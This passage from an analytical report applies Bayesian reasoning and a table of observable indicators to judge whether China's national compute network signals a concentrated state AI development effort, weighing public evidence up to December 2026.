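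$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.85} \approx 0.11$$

The belief rises from 10 to 11 percent. An analyst who started at 50 percent would move only to about 53. The monitoring system and the marketplace would add little evidence, because they come from the same policy and are also likely under both readings.

An order that reserved several of the largest clusters for one laboratory would be strong evidence for the concentrated reading. If the chance of seeing such an order were 40 percent under that reading and 4 percent under the ordinary one, finding one would raise the probability of the concentrated reading from 11 to 55 percent. A thorough search that found none would lower it only to about 7 percent, because the government might have kept the order secret.

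### Observations that would tell the readings apart

The most useful signs that the network is preparing for one concentrated effort are those that a policy of filling idle data centres would rarely produce. ChinaTalk says it would change its verdict if the government or major investors radically centralised resources, or if the tone of public statements changed. The table lists more specific signs.

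| Observation | What would point to a concentrated effort | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority rules | One project has first claim on large clusters | Plans for the network name no authority that can assign an owner's chips |
| Displaced customers | Owners cancel contracts to free chips for the state | Moonshot closed new subscriptions in July, citing heavy demand |
| Compulsory dispatch | Owners have to accept jobs from a platform | MIIT's scheme relies on owners who register their capacity |
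| Secrecy | Large sites disappear from official reports | Partly seen: some owners publish little, but Zhengzhou's size and uses are public |
| Diverted chips | Most new chips go to one user | Several large buyers complain of shortages |
| Merged laboratories | Leading labs share staff, data and chips | DeepSeek and Moonshot raise money separately |
| Defence catalogue | Data centres have to meet military requirements | The draft law doesn't list the catalogue's contents |

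Some of these signs are easy to misread. Demand for Moonshot's new model is enough to explain why the company turned away new subscribers, so the decision does not show that the state had taken its chips. A firm losing capacity it had already paid for would be stronger evidence, especially if several firms lost theirs in the same month and one laboratory began a very large training run soon afterwards.

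A platform that gives priority to hospitals or emergency services is doing what any public utility might do. A priority rule would be significant evidence of preparation for one concentrated effort if it applied to months-long training runs and named a particular model developer, or if owners faced penalties for refusing the work.

Secrecy is the hardest sign to interpret. Some owners of large sites publish little about them, but companies everywhere keep such details from competitors. Harithas suggests that China could hide a large cluster at an energy-intensive site such as an aluminium smelter, and that the United States might learn of a major advance only one or two years later. Estimates of China's chip supply may be wrong by a third or more, so they can't rule out a hidden site larger than Zhengzhou.

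A site that took most of the country's new chips would be much harder to hide. Eighty percent of the capacity added between June and September 2026 would equal about 330,000 H100s and draw nearly half a gigawatt. Chip makers' sales, the building's cooling equipment and complaints from other buyers would all give clues. A chip shortage alone proves little, because demand for AI has risen so quickly. Analysts could learn more by comparing the number of chips that Huawei and other manufacturers produce with the number that known customers receive. An unexplained difference that kept growing while big companies' orders went unfilled would be much stronger evidence of a concentrated effort than any dispatch platform.
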